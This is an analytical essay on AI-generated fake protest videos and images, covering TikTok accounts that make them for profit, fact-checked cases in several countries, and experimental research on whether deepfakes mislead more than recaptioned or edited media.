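In January 2026, the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es published *TikTok polarization industry*, an investigation of 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of invented protests. The videos were set in 18 countries and had more than 89 million views. Some showed Venezuelans weeping with joy in the streets or Iranians calling for freedom. Others showed police arresting pro-Palestinian protesters in London, or huge marches in support of the Spanish government.

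These totals work out to about 11 videos per account and 15,000 views per video. The typical video probably had far fewer views, because some reached four million and raised the average a lot. There were also fewer viewers than views, since someone who watched five of the videos counts at least five times.

Viewers can't check an AI-generated image against an original, as they can with an altered picture, or against an older copy, as they can with a recycled one.

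### Protest videos as a business

Maldita.es contacted someone who ran at least three of the accounts. This person confirmed that the aim was to make money and explained how.

The makers of these videos pick a country in the news and use a video generator, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, to create scenes of marches there. The people in the scenes wave flags and speak to the camera, angrily or in tears. Some call for a protest on a particular date or support a candidate.

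Emotion leads people who care about the cause to comment, share and follow, often after the post asks them to, and TikTok's algorithm shows the video to more people. The account holder told Maldita.es that an account could gain 50,000 followers in three or four days if the trend was strong. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), a policy report on the same investigation, describes an account that gained 10,000 in nine days.

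An account with 10,000 followers can qualify for TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which pays for videos longer than a minute. The account holder estimated the income at roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month. An account holder can instead sell the account, at a price that rises with the number of followers.

There is good evidence that money is the motive. Many profiles openly asked for help to reach 10,000 followers, some offered accounts for sale, and several of the larger accounts had recently started posting videos longer than a minute. The evidence about earnings is weaker. The income figure comes from one person, and people who sell accounts have a reason to exaggerate how easily accounts grow. More than 60 of the 550 accounts, about one in nine, had passed 10,000 followers, so most had not reached the point where TikTok might pay them. Maldita.es concludes that TikTok is directly funding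 such videos, but does not say how many accounts TikTok had paid.

AI-generated protest scenes cost almost nothing to make, so people can post them in bulk. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a "brute force" approach of posting large numbers of AI-generated videos in the hope that a few will catch on. If one video in 200 gets four million views, the approach can work even if nobody watches the other 199. Photographers can't work this way because they have to travel to the places they photograph, and people who recycle old footage have to find a crowd that could pass for one in the right country.

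Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and accounts that specialise in mass-producing such material posted over 80% of it. The hashtags covered subjects such as health, history and Donald Trump, and the data came from only a few days, so these percentages may not hold for protest videos.

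Maldita.es found signs in individual accounts that invented protests are one product of a much wider trade in AI-generated content. Some accounts had tried AI-generated babies or tarot readings before they moved on to protests, and went back to such subjects when the news changed. The protest videos got more views.

People who make these videos as a business don't need to support the causes they depict. One account posted videos supporting both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election, hours apart. Other accounts used slogans vague enough to suit any party. A fake video of a march for a politician is therefore poor evidence that the politician's supporters made it. If makers choose subjects by following the news, they will also tend to generate crowds for causes that are already getting attention, whichever side that helps.

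The videos can mislead people whatever the motive. Maldita.es judged from the comments that many viewers thought the scenes were genuine and current. Some of the videos had an AI label, but other accounts, including large verified ones, then shared such videos as real. Translated versions reached Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Anyone who buys an account whose followers mostly share one political view also gains an audience with that view.

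### Larger crowds and worse unrest

Fact-checkers examined several sets of invented protest pictures between August and November 2026. Most made a protest look larger, but the French ones made real unrest look worse.

| Invented pictures | Who published them | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Student protests in Australia, August | Facebook pages, at least two of them run from Sri Lanka | Real protests looked larger |
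| Far-right marches in Europe, September | TikTok accounts | Protests that never took place looked huge |
| Unrest in France, October | For the best-known picture, a news website, then accounts that left out the AI label | Real unrest looked worse |
| A march with British flags, November | Unidentified | Support for the marchers' cause looked larger |

In Australia, thousands of students walked out of class on 13 August to protest against Pauline Hanson, the leader of the right-wing party One Nation. Many people shared genuine pictures of the protests in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. In *AI images flood Facebook after anti-Hanson student protests*, Lee found AI-generated pictures on four Facebook pages. A page called Australian Pride posted one of a city street packed with what appeared to be more people than had attended. The text on the picture correctly said that thousands had rallied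 against Hanson. A reader who looked up the claim would have found news reports that supported it, and might then have trusted the picture more.

The crowd in another page's image included the same dark-haired student several times. A picture from a page called Aussie Pulse 360 showed students outside Parliament House in Canberra, but they had gathered on a university campus and marched through nearby streets. The false location made the students seem to be confronting the country's leaders.

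A page called Australian Land invented a protester's opinions in a video of a reporter interviewing a student, who asks how people can move forward "when aspiring leaders keep spreading hate". The student's stack of papers vanishes after a second, and a banner in the background reads "STUDENTS AGAST racism HHANSON". The page had published dozens of similar street interviews, many featuring people with strikingly similar faces.

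Users in Sri Lanka ran both Australian Pride and Australian Land. This is consistent with the profit motive, since the business depends on following the news in other countries, but doesn't prove it. The motive is also hard to infer from the pictures. Australian Pride's headline began with "Go to hell", which might have pleased Hanson's opponents or angered her supporters, and comments from either group would have helped the page. Lee notes that fact-checkers had previously found AI-generated videos of anti-immigration rallies in Australia, so people have used the same technique to make protests on both sides of the issue look larger.

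The marches in the September videos did not take place. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reports that many such videos appeared on TikTok, and Euronews' *Vídeos de IA de protestas contra la inmigración se viralizan en TikTok* (2026) says the protests they showed were against immigration. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Videos auf TikTok*, a fact-check for the Austrian site Mimikama, describes videos showing crowds with flags in six European countries and a reporter with a broadcaster's logo. According to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*, several of the German videos had messages favourable to the AfD.

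Fact-checkers could trace the recycled AfD videos of January 2025 to marches against the party. An AI-generated video of a march has no original footage to trace, and its maker can choose the flags, the chants and the city. Adding a fake reporter also makes it look as if a news organisation has confirmed the event.

Experts told Euronews that the videos aimed to "amplify societal polarisation". They may be right, but the Maldita.es investigation suggests that the creators could have been making money, and increasing polarisation without caring about it. The videos might look the same in either case, so investigators would have to examine the accounts' other posts. If an account had also promoted the opposite cause, the people running it would more likely be seeking followers.

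The British video, shared thousands of times, shows a large crowd marching slowly with Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags. A man's voice claims mainstream news outlets won't show the march and tells viewers to "look at the size of this crowd". Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) found visual glitches typical of AI-generated video.

The voice draws attention to the size of the crowd, which is the false part. Viewers could check the claim by looking for news coverage, since local and national outlets would probably have reported a march of tens of thousands of people through a British town. But the voice also gives viewers a reason to ignore this check, because someone who accepts that the media are hiding the march will treat the lack of coverage as confirmation.

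Some pictures of large crowds fit the solidarity frame, but a large crowd doesn't necessarily make viewers more sympathetic. A picture of an invented far-right march could encourage people who agree with the march and frighten people who don't. None of these fact-checks measured either reaction.

### The robbed couple in Paris

The French pictures appeared during real disorder. Student protests had broken out in late September. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a report by a European network of fact-checkers, describes how far-right groups in Europe and supporters of President Trump immediately presented these protests as proof that Europe was collapsing because of immigrants. Clashes and looting accompanied protests over the rising cost of living on 17 October.

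That evening, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the news channel BFMTV, said on air that attackers had robbed a couple aged around 80 at Place de la République in Paris and left them almost naked. He said he had just read this in information from the police. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) notes that he did not claim to have seen the attack. The live pictures behind him showed barricades, debris and police, but not the couple.

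A picture of the couple in their underwear appeared on X the same day. Summers reports in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that it came from an Israeli account whose user confirmed to the BBC that it was AI-generated. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) identifies the publisher as the website Infos-Israel.news, which had labelled the picture as AI content. According to the post, the couple were near the presidential palace, which is in a different part of Paris from Place de la République.

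Other people then shared the picture without the label. On 18 October, the X account WarMonitor3 described it as a widely circulating photo of police helping the couple after the robbery. By the next day, one post with a picture of the couple had more than three million views. Some far-right accounts added unsupported claims about the victims' religion and the attackers' identities.

In about a day, an unconfirmed story had therefore acquired what looked like photographic proof, without anyone involved needing to plan it. Rizet repeated a message he had received, the website labelled its picture, and many of the people who shared the picture later probably thought it was a photograph. A label on the first post could not prevent that mistake, just as an accurate caption on KNBC's video of burning police cars could not stop people from reusing the video with a false date.

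Fact-checkers quickly showed that the picture was fake, partly by detecting SynthID, a Google watermark that OpenAI's tools also add. This did not establish whether the attack had happened. The Paris prosecutor's office said on 19 October that it had no information to support the story, which makes the attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Unlike the pictures of enormous crowds, the couple's picture contains only a few people, but it shows apparent victims and can lead viewers to judge all the protesters by what a few robbers supposedly did. An Australian man used it in a video about the riots and called the scene humiliating for the couple and for Western civilisation. His video also included a supposed aerial photograph of Paris, with fires and smoke around the Eiffel Tower, which he said looked like "the apocalypse". That image was also AI-generated, and it lacked the Seine and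 the large park in front of the tower.

*Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) reports that the picture of the couple shocked many people as images of the destruction spread online. *Οι AI φωτογραφίες από τις διαδηλώσεις που έκαναν τον γύρο του κόσμου* (2026), an article from the Greek news site Enikos, mentions two other fakes that circulated among real photographs of the riots, one showing a "Pink Panther" and the other showing Palestinian flags below the Eiffel Tower. The flags could give viewers a false idea of what the protests were about, although they did not make the unrest look more violent.

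### Calls to join a protest

Views and shares show that a picture reached people, but not that it persuaded them. Attendance at a protest would be stronger evidence of persuasion, and some people who make AI-generated scenes ask viewers to attend one.

In Moldova, at least 25 TikTok accounts promoted a protest planned for 25 March 2026. *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova*, a study by DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, traces the activity back to late February. The accounts targeted President Maia Sandu and the ruling Party of Action and Solidarity, both pro-European. The videos called the party corrupt and illegitimate and demanded early elections.

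DFRLab found that "seeder" accounts posted AI-generated videos of angry crowds, and other accounts amplified them. Most of the accounts had identical or very similar profile pictures, showing the Moldovan coat of arms and the words "Moldovan sovereigntists". The early posts also named local TikTok influencers who had expressed pro-Russian views, and these influencers then shared the calls to protest or made their own.

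DFRLab counted more than 26.3 million likes, comments and other engagements across all the accounts, and three influencers received about 23.6 million of them, or roughly 90%. But these totals include videos unrelated to the protest, so they are a poor measure of interest in it.

An account created on 12 March that posted only about the protest, mostly in Russian, is a better guide to the public's interest. In seven days it had over 140,000 views, nearly 6,000 likes and 561 shares, or about one share for every 250 views. Even these figures may overstate that interest, because DFRLab suspects that other accounts helped to boost them.

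No protest took place on 25 March, which shows that widely viewed pictures of crowds are not enough to produce a crowd. In theory, such pictures could help, because a large protest is safer and more likely to achieve something, so people may be more willing to join if they think many others will come. If the Moldovan videos created that impression, it did not bring people onto the streets.

Even without a protest, the videos may have persuaded some people. A viewer could have lost confidence in the government and still stayed at home. DFRLab did not measure opinions, so it could not have detected this. The experiment by White and colleagues showed that beliefs about a march can change without a measurable change in willingness to attend one, so a lack of action is weak evidence that beliefs have stayed the same.

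The campaign also had problems unrelated to its pictures. Nobody had given the authorities the notice of a protest that Moldovan law requires, and the police had publicly warned that the posts might be an attempt to destabilise the country. After the police and the press exposed some of the accounts, several posts became unavailable, though it is unclear whether TikTok or the account holders removed them. A real organisation might have had more success with the same videos, or succeeded without them.

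DFRLab suggests that 25 March may have been a test of the network's ability to mobilise people. The accounts continued posting afterwards, and one influencer used an AI-generated crowd to call for a "national uprising" in the central square of the capital, Chișinău. This is evidence of a longer campaign, but it does not show that anyone intended 25 March as a test, since a serious attempt that failed would look much the same to outside observers.

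The evidence of a political aim is stronger for the Moldovan network than for the accounts Maldita.es investigated, because the network had promoted the same side for some time. One of its main accounts contrasted an idealised Soviet past with a poor and bleak Moldova under European integration. It also posted a cartoon of Moldovan and Russian border officers embracing at a shared checkpoint, although Ukraine lies between the two countries. Someone who only wanted followers would have had less reason to be so consistent, but the consistency doesn't show who directed the accounts or whether anyone paid their operators.

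In France, a similar call came before a day of real protests. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI‑Plakate mobilisieren angeblichen Gelbwesten‑Termin am 17. Oktober*, reported on 19 September that new TikTok accounts were spreading AI-generated posters that gave 17 October as an "official" date for the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that began in 2018. No established organisation appeared to be behind the call.

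The matching date is weak evidence that the posters led to the protests of 17 October. France had already seen weeks of protests, and people were angry about the cost of living. The date was a Saturday, when many people are free to demonstrate. The posters might have helped people to settle on a day, or the protesters might never have seen them. Researchers could investigate by asking protesters how they had heard about the protests.

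### Symbols that nobody mistakes for photographs

Protest movements also use AI-generated images without pretending that they show real scenes. Taiwan's Bluebird movement began in May 2024, when more than 100,000 people demonstrated in Taipei against reforms that expanded parliament's powers of investigation. Two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, together held a majority in parliament and supported the reforms, while President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) opposed them. The movement later grew into a campaign to remove up to 31 legislators through recall votes.

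In *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, Weener and Chang (2026) studied the movement on Threads, Meta's social network. They collected 62,321 posts from May 2024 to June 2025 that contained the Chinese word for "bluebird", along with 21,572 images. They used GPT-4o to classify the text and images, and compared how often posts appeared on screens with how often people liked, reposted or replied to them.

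Photographs of people got the largest share of views, likes and reposts, divided about evenly between protest crowds and other pictures of people. Crowd photographs got relatively few replies, while the other pictures of people got many. Weener and Chang think this is because many of those pictures showed legislators, whose actions people wanted to argue about. AI-generated images were common in the movement, but photographs were still the main way of getting attention.

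Pictures that were not photographs made up a larger share of reposts than of views or likes. Many were AI-generated animals and plants, often based on puns. The first demonstration took place on Qingdao East Road. The Chinese for "blue bird", *qīngniǎo*, resembles "Qingdao", and activists adopted the phrase after Meta announced that it would promote less political content. "Winter deer" sounds like "East Road" in Chinese, and one popular image combined a bird and a deer. Another showed a whale wrapped around Taiwan.

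Opponents of the DPP also used animals, portraying President Lai as a toad because one word for the animal includes a sound like his surname. They extended the toad to DPP legislators after the party's parliamentary group posted a message supporting the South Korean president's declaration of martial law. Goblins began as a way to mock the Taiwan People's Party over allegations of sexual harassment, but became an insult for the DPP when similar allegations emerged there. Weener and Chang call such attacks "kawaii toxicity", after the Japanese word for cute, because the appealing style makes the hostility look harmless.

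A picture of a bird with antlers isn't presented as a photograph of a real scene, so viewers can respond to its message without forming a false belief about the event, such as how many people marched. The pictures of toads and goblins can still be unfair, and they may change how people feel about a politician without giving them any information. In this respect, they are closer to political cartoons than to the invented march in Britain.

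Weener and Chang conclude from the number of reposts that the AI-generated symbols helped to mobilise people, but they did not track whether people who reposted a blue bird also went to a demonstration. The repost count also covers all pictures other than photographs, which could include timetables and maps that people share because they are useful. The animals circulated in a large movement, but their contribution to its size is unknown.

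Weener and Chang report that posts against the DPP had 28% more views than posts against the KMT, while posts against the KMT had 45% more reposts. They interpret this as a gap between what the Threads algorithm promoted and what users wanted to spread. But the collection also had about 35% more posts against the DPP than against the KMT (14.3% of all posts, compared with 10.6%). If the view counts are totals, the average post against the DPP had slightly fewer views, and the algorithm may not have favoured it.

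In Iran, it was harder to tell symbolic pictures from supposed records of events. *Generative AI as a Protest Tool* examines pictures posted on X and Instagram during the 2025 and 2026 protests against the political system. Dissidents widely used AI to create or modify pictures to mobilise people, publicise the protests abroad and help people grieve for protesters who had been killed.

A memorial picture can be meaningful to mourners who know exactly how it was made. Pictures meant for people abroad are riskier, because those viewers have few ways to compare them with what is happening in the streets. If a picture looks like a photograph, they may treat it as evidence, and when they learn that it was AI-generated, they may distrust genuine photographs.

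The study found that the growing use of AI made real and fake images harder to tell apart, and that the Iranian state exploited the confusion to question the legitimacy of the protests. AI-generated scenes of Iranian protests came from dissidents and also from some of the accounts that Maldita.es investigated, so the government could have used fakes made for profit to discredit people who had no part in making them.

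## Whether AI pictures mislead more than older methods

An AI-generated picture could be worse than an old picture with a false caption by looking more believable, changing viewers' beliefs more, costing less to make, or fitting the desired story more closely. These differences don't always occur together. A video that most viewers distrust can still damage someone's reputation, and a picture that is no more convincing than an old one can do more harm if people can make thousands like it.

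Experiments can measure how believable each picture is and how much it changes people's beliefs. It is harder to study the supply of false pictures in an experiment, and that supply depends partly on what the pictures cost to make and how well they fit the claims they are meant to support.

### Crowds enlarged and shrunk with AI

The experiment that deals most directly with protests is in *Seeing is Deceiving?* (Scholz and Weidmann, 2025). The researchers took authentic protest photographs, including some from Chile on 25 October 2019, and used a generative image model to make versions with larger and smaller crowds. Participants saw a series of these as social media images and estimated how many people were at the protest. Compared with the originals, they gave higher estimates when the crowd had been enlarged and lower ones when it had been reduced.

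People who see more marchers won't necessarily report more. If participants had noticed the alterations, they could have ignored the added people or distrusted the whole picture. The summary of the experiment gives the direction of both effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether doubling the visible crowd doubles people's estimates or raises them by a tenth.

The experiment also compared altered pictures only with their originals. No group saw a tightly cropped photograph or a falsely captioned photograph of a larger march, so the experiment can't show whether AI distorts estimates more than older methods do. A genuine photograph of 50,000 people with a false caption should mislead viewers about as much as an AI-generated picture of a crowd that size, if they trust both equally.

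Scholz (2025), whose dissertation *Computer Vision for Protest Analysis* includes this work, concludes that manipulated images of crowds threaten public perception. That is reasonable when people estimate crowd size from pictures alone. In ordinary life, many people also see an attendance figure from the police or the organisers, which might reduce the effect.

A distorted estimate matters more if it changes what people think of the protest or whether they join it. Two sets of German experiments tested this with information about turnout rather than altered pictures. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) found that learning about high turnout made people think the movement could achieve more, but did not change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote.

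Before a protest and counter-protest, Hager, Hensel and Hermle gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement either low or high official estimates of turnout. Higher estimates for their own side made the left-leaning movement's supporters more willing to protest and the right-leaning movement's supporters less willing. The estimated size of the opposing group made no difference. If pictures have the same effect, a fake image of a large far-right march could keep some sympathisers at home, perhaps because they think enough people are already going.

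### The same false claim in three kinds of video

To test whether AI makes a false claim more misleading, researchers need to present the same claim in several formats. Most experiments that do this use videos of politicians, so their results apply only indirectly to protests. They compare deepfakes, in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something, with text or with "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing.

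Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed each of 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used a clip from a 2021 interview in which she stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. One group saw the clip with an accurate caption, and another saw it with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine.

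The other two groups saw the same false caption with a changed video. For the cheapfake, the researchers cut in audio from another interview in which von der Leyen said Christian refugees were welcome. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded a statement that Christian refugees from Ukraine were "particularly welcome", and the app Reface matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7. Higher numbers mean that people found the post more credible, agreed more that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, or thought more highly of her integrity.

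| What people saw | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The article gives 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but this appears to be a misprint, since its confidence intervals and overall average fit 2.73.)

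People found the deepfake significantly less credible than each of the other posts. Even so, it increased belief in the false claim by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the accurate post, and the cheapfake increased it by about 0.4. The difference between the two fakes could easily be due to chance, so there is no evidence here that AI was better at creating a false belief.

The false caption alone did not raise belief by a statistically significant amount. This is only weak evidence that recaptioning is harmless, because the estimated increase was about half that of the cheapfake, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect differences in credibility rather than belief. The recaptioned video also did not differ significantly from either fake.

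Only the deepfake significantly lowered people's opinion of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the accurate post. But the deepfake and cheapfake groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this result does not show that AI does more damage to reputations. Two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

The measure of false belief also has a weakness. It was a single statement about von der Leyen's views, similar to a question the researchers had used to check what people thought the post said. Some participants may have been repeating the message rather than stating a belief. The researchers found no effect on responses to three broader statements, such as one about benefits for refugees from Christian countries.

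Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested a wider range of accusations by showing 2,085 people either text or fake videos suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos worsened people's attitudes to the politician and their emotions, and made them less willing to vote for him or her, whether Dan had used simple editing or AI. The same accusations in text alone did not cause substantial damage.

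In this experiment, the important difference was between video and text. Because Dan varied the scandal, the result is less likely to depend on the details of one clip. But participants had no earlier opinion of the politician, who was fictitious, so the damage was probably greater than it would have been for someone familiar.

Other researchers have found less difference between video and text. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people found deepfakes about as credible as false claims in text or audio. In an experiment described in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025), Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate without special training to make deepfakes about two Irish politicians, and showed 443 people in Ireland a false story as text, audio or video.

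About 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading the text, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a higher-quality deepfake from a paid service. This is some of the best evidence that AI can increase the effect of a false story, and that better tools increase it more.

The effects on voting were less consistent. The paid-service deepfake reduced people's willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 23%, while audio alone reduced it by 31%. None of the deepfakes about Mary Lou McDonald changed people's willingness to vote for her. A more realistic fake was better at creating false memories but had no clear advantage in changing willingness to vote for a politician.

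### Fakes that people doubt

Weikmann and colleagues found that a post could be less credible and still increase false belief. They suggest that people remembered seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words despite their doubts, but they did not test this explanation. Some viewers may instead have thought the clip looked wrong but the claim was probably true, since von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat who had stressed Christian values.

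A larger experiment also found that a video can influence people who don't believe it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed deepfakes or genuine speeches to over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake showed the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Another showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

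Participants found these videos far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. This effect was largest among the politicians' initial supporters and had mostly disappeared by the end of the week. The videos did not change people's views on the issues, such as whether they supported the Capitol riot.

Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In Dan's experiment, by contrast, a fact-check greatly reduced or removed the damage. Clearing an invented person of a specific scandal may be easier than undoing viewers' reaction to a familiar politician saying something shocking, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

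Fake protest pictures could be more believable than these videos. A viewer who knows Pelosi's politics has good reason to doubt that she praised rioters, but has no similar knowledge of an unfamiliar crowd, and large marches and burning cars are common enough to be plausible. The harm to a politician in these experiments may be a poor guide to the harm a movement would suffer, because a crowd has no single reputation to damage.

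### Realism and apparent proof

A picture can be realistic without proving much. A convincing photograph of an empty street with smoke in the distance is weak evidence for the headline "Protesters burn down town hall", while a less polished picture of people throwing torches into the building seems like much stronger evidence.

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 US participants 20 AI-generated pictures, each with a false headline, and 20 real photographs with true headlines. Participants first rated each picture's realism without seeing the headline, then separately rated how much evidence the picture gave for the headline. Later, they saw each pair again and rated how much they believed the headline, from 0 to 10.

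With the other ratings held constant, belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point participants gave the picture for realism, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point they gave it for evidence. A picture rated three points more realistic would therefore go with about 1.1 points more belief. Average belief was 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones.

These figures show only an association because the researchers did not make realistic and unrealistic versions of the same picture. A plausible scene may both look more realistic and make its headline easier to believe. The experiment also did not include false headlines with old photographs or no picture, so it can't show whether AI-generated pictures mislead more than either.

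Guo and colleagues chose animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena as subjects, and avoided politics so that people's existing opinions would have less influence. Experiments with authentic pictures have shown that those opinions often affect reactions to protests, so a picture's realism may affect beliefs about a march less than beliefs about an unusual animal.

*Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* reports two experiments in which 890 German speakers saw posts by fictional campaign groups, with real photographs or AI-generated images. It found no effect of how strongly the AI-generated images seemed to document an event on people's reactions to them. The experiments measured outcomes other than belief in a false headline, so they don't directly contradict Guo and colleagues' result, but they are a reason not to assume that it applies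 to political pictures.

After participants had rated the headlines, Guo and colleagues told them which were false. Belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the fall was no smaller for headlines that had been paired with more realistic pictures. But when participants rated the headlines again, they were asked to use the corrections and saw no pictures, so this doesn't show that corrections work as well in a feed where the picture is still visible.

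### What better generators could change

Many of these experiments used tools that are now out of date. Weikmann and colleagues collected their data in April and May 2023 with a phone app and a human imitator. Petrova's 2026 article describes a 2021 experiment with voice actors and visible glitches. Guo and colleagues took their pictures from a Reddit forum for the image generator Midjourney and deliberately included unrealistic ones. The experiments that compare AI with simpler methods all appeared in 2025 or earlier, before the generators in use in late 2026.

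Better generators have probably reduced the credibility disadvantage that Weikmann and colleagues found. They note that some earlier experiments found no difference in credibility between high-quality deepfakes and authentic videos. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies in which people could tell real pictures from fake ones only slightly better than chance. The false memories in Murphy's experiment also suggest that results from crude fakes understate the effects good ones can have.

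But realism can help AI pictures mislead only up to a point. A perfect AI-generated picture of a burning police car would look as real as the genuine 2020 video that people recycled during the Los Angeles protests. A better generator could make much more convincing fakes than clumsy photo editing, but it would mostly just match the realism of recaptioned images, and recaptioning was the most common method in the largest count of fact-checks. A generator can mislead more than recaptioning only by showing something that no available photograph shows.

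Researchers could test whether AI pictures are more persuasive than old photographs by using one false claim about a protest. One group would see the claim with the best old photograph researchers can find for it, a second would see it with a picture from a current generator, and a third would see it without a picture. Researchers could then ask about credibility, crowd size and support for the protesters, and repeat the questions a week later. If the generated picture changed beliefs much more than the old photograph, the case that AI pictures are more persuasive would be far stronger.

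### Cost and fit

Reusing an old picture takes almost no effort, so the effort AI saves depends on what someone wants to show. Anyone can find a picture of a generic burning car in minutes, but they may search for days without finding one of a million people outside a particular town hall, under the right flags. Before image generators, they would have had to edit a picture by hand, which took skill, or stage the scene.

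Recycled images have often been altered or contain details that don't match the new claim, and fact-checkers can find these flaws. For example, the chants in the AfD videos had been replaced, and the street shown in the Los Angeles brick rumour was in New Jersey.

Thousands of people marched in Philadelphia on 28 March 2026. Broad Street Review's *A fake photo of Philly's No Kings 3 march went viral* (2026) describes an AI-generated aerial view of the march that showed tens of thousands packed into the blocks around City Hall. An old photograph could have matched this only if a similar crowd had once filled the same streets and someone had photographed it from above.

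*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) says generative AI is a relatively cheap and scalable tool for influence campaigns, and that it makes them harder to expose by helping people avoid reusing existing pictures. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly says AI expands the scope and scale of disinformation. These arguments are about what the technology makes possible, and they don't measure how many more people end up with false beliefs.

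AI pictures could have a larger effect than older methods even if they are no more persuasive, because people can make more of them. Suppose someone finds ten old clips that suit a story, and each gets 50,000 views, for a total of 500,000. With a video generator, the same person makes 200 clips. Even if these average only 15,000 views, about the average for the protest videos that Maldita.es investigated, the total is 3 million. If every view has the same effect, the generated clips have six times the total effect of the old ones.

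In practice, the increase would probably be smaller. Some people would see several of the clips, and later ones may affect them less than the first. Hameleers and colleagues found that watching a deepfake twice increased the damage among American participants but did not make its claims more believable. People also have limited time, so new fakes may partly replace old ones in their feeds. The number of AI-generated pictures online therefore overstates how much AI has added to the problem.

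On this evidence, AI's main advantage is that it supplies pictures that fit a story, with less effort and no original to trace. The evidence that each AI picture is more persuasive is weaker. Dan found no difference between simple and AI-based fakes. In the experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, the deepfake was less credible than the cheapfake and did not create significantly more false belief. Murphy's results on false memories do suggest a stronger effect, but Murphy compared deepfakes with text.

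How much better an AI image fits than old footage also depends on the event. Guardian Nigeria reports that supporters of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson used both AI-generated images and old footage to exaggerate the size of a "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London, which police estimated at 60,000 people. London has held many large marches, so there was plenty of real footage to reuse. An image generator makes a much bigger difference in a small town that has never had a march of that size, because no such footage exists.

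## Fitting pictures to particular audiences

When extra pictures cost almost nothing, people can fit them to the viewer as well as to the story. Tailoring means choosing or making different pictures for different audiences to persuade each one better. Partisan outlets already do a rough version when they pick photographs for readers who mostly share their politics.

Someone who wants people to oppose a march might show a smashed window to shopkeepers, a stuck ambulance to nurses and a burning flag to veterans. To do this well, they would have to know who belongs to each group, predict which picture will persuade them, make the pictures, deliver them and find out what effect they had. The evidence that people can make and deliver such pictures is much stronger than the evidence that they can predict the effects.

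### Knowing the audience

Data brokers collect information about internet users and sell advertisers lists of people sorted by age, sex or interests. They infer much of this from the websites people visit. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested how accurate these lists are in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* In early 2016, they asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ad's appearances reached men in this group. The figure was 72% for the best platform and 40% for the worst. Choosing internet users at random would have given about 26.5%.

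The brokers' own records were less accurate. On average, they identified men correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is probably partly because families share devices, since accuracy was 51% in households without children and 37% in households with them. Records of interests appeared more accurate. About 87% of the people on lists of sports fans were interested in sport, but so were 67% of all Australians.

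These tests are now ten years old. Neumann and Tucker's *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* later found that advertisers and publishers could reach people who make decisions about business technology more accurately with their own data than with bought lists. A political party or a social media platform may therefore know its audience better than the brokers did. But neither study tested profiles of people's personalities or views on protest, so the idea that anyone could buy a reliable list of people who fear disorder or distrust the police is conjecture.

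### Predicting which picture will work

*PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents the Personalized Visual Persuasion dataset, built to study how different people respond to persuasive pictures. It contains 28,454 pictures, some from the image generator DALL-E and some from Google searches, for 596 messages about everyday behaviour, such as "Do not smoke". The pictures use nine strategies, such as showing a good result of the behaviour or showing that many other people do it.

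The raters were 2,521 Koreans. Each saw up to 54 pictures for one message and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly each picture motivated them to follow the message. Four people rated each picture. The raters also answered questionnaires about their personality, values and moral views.

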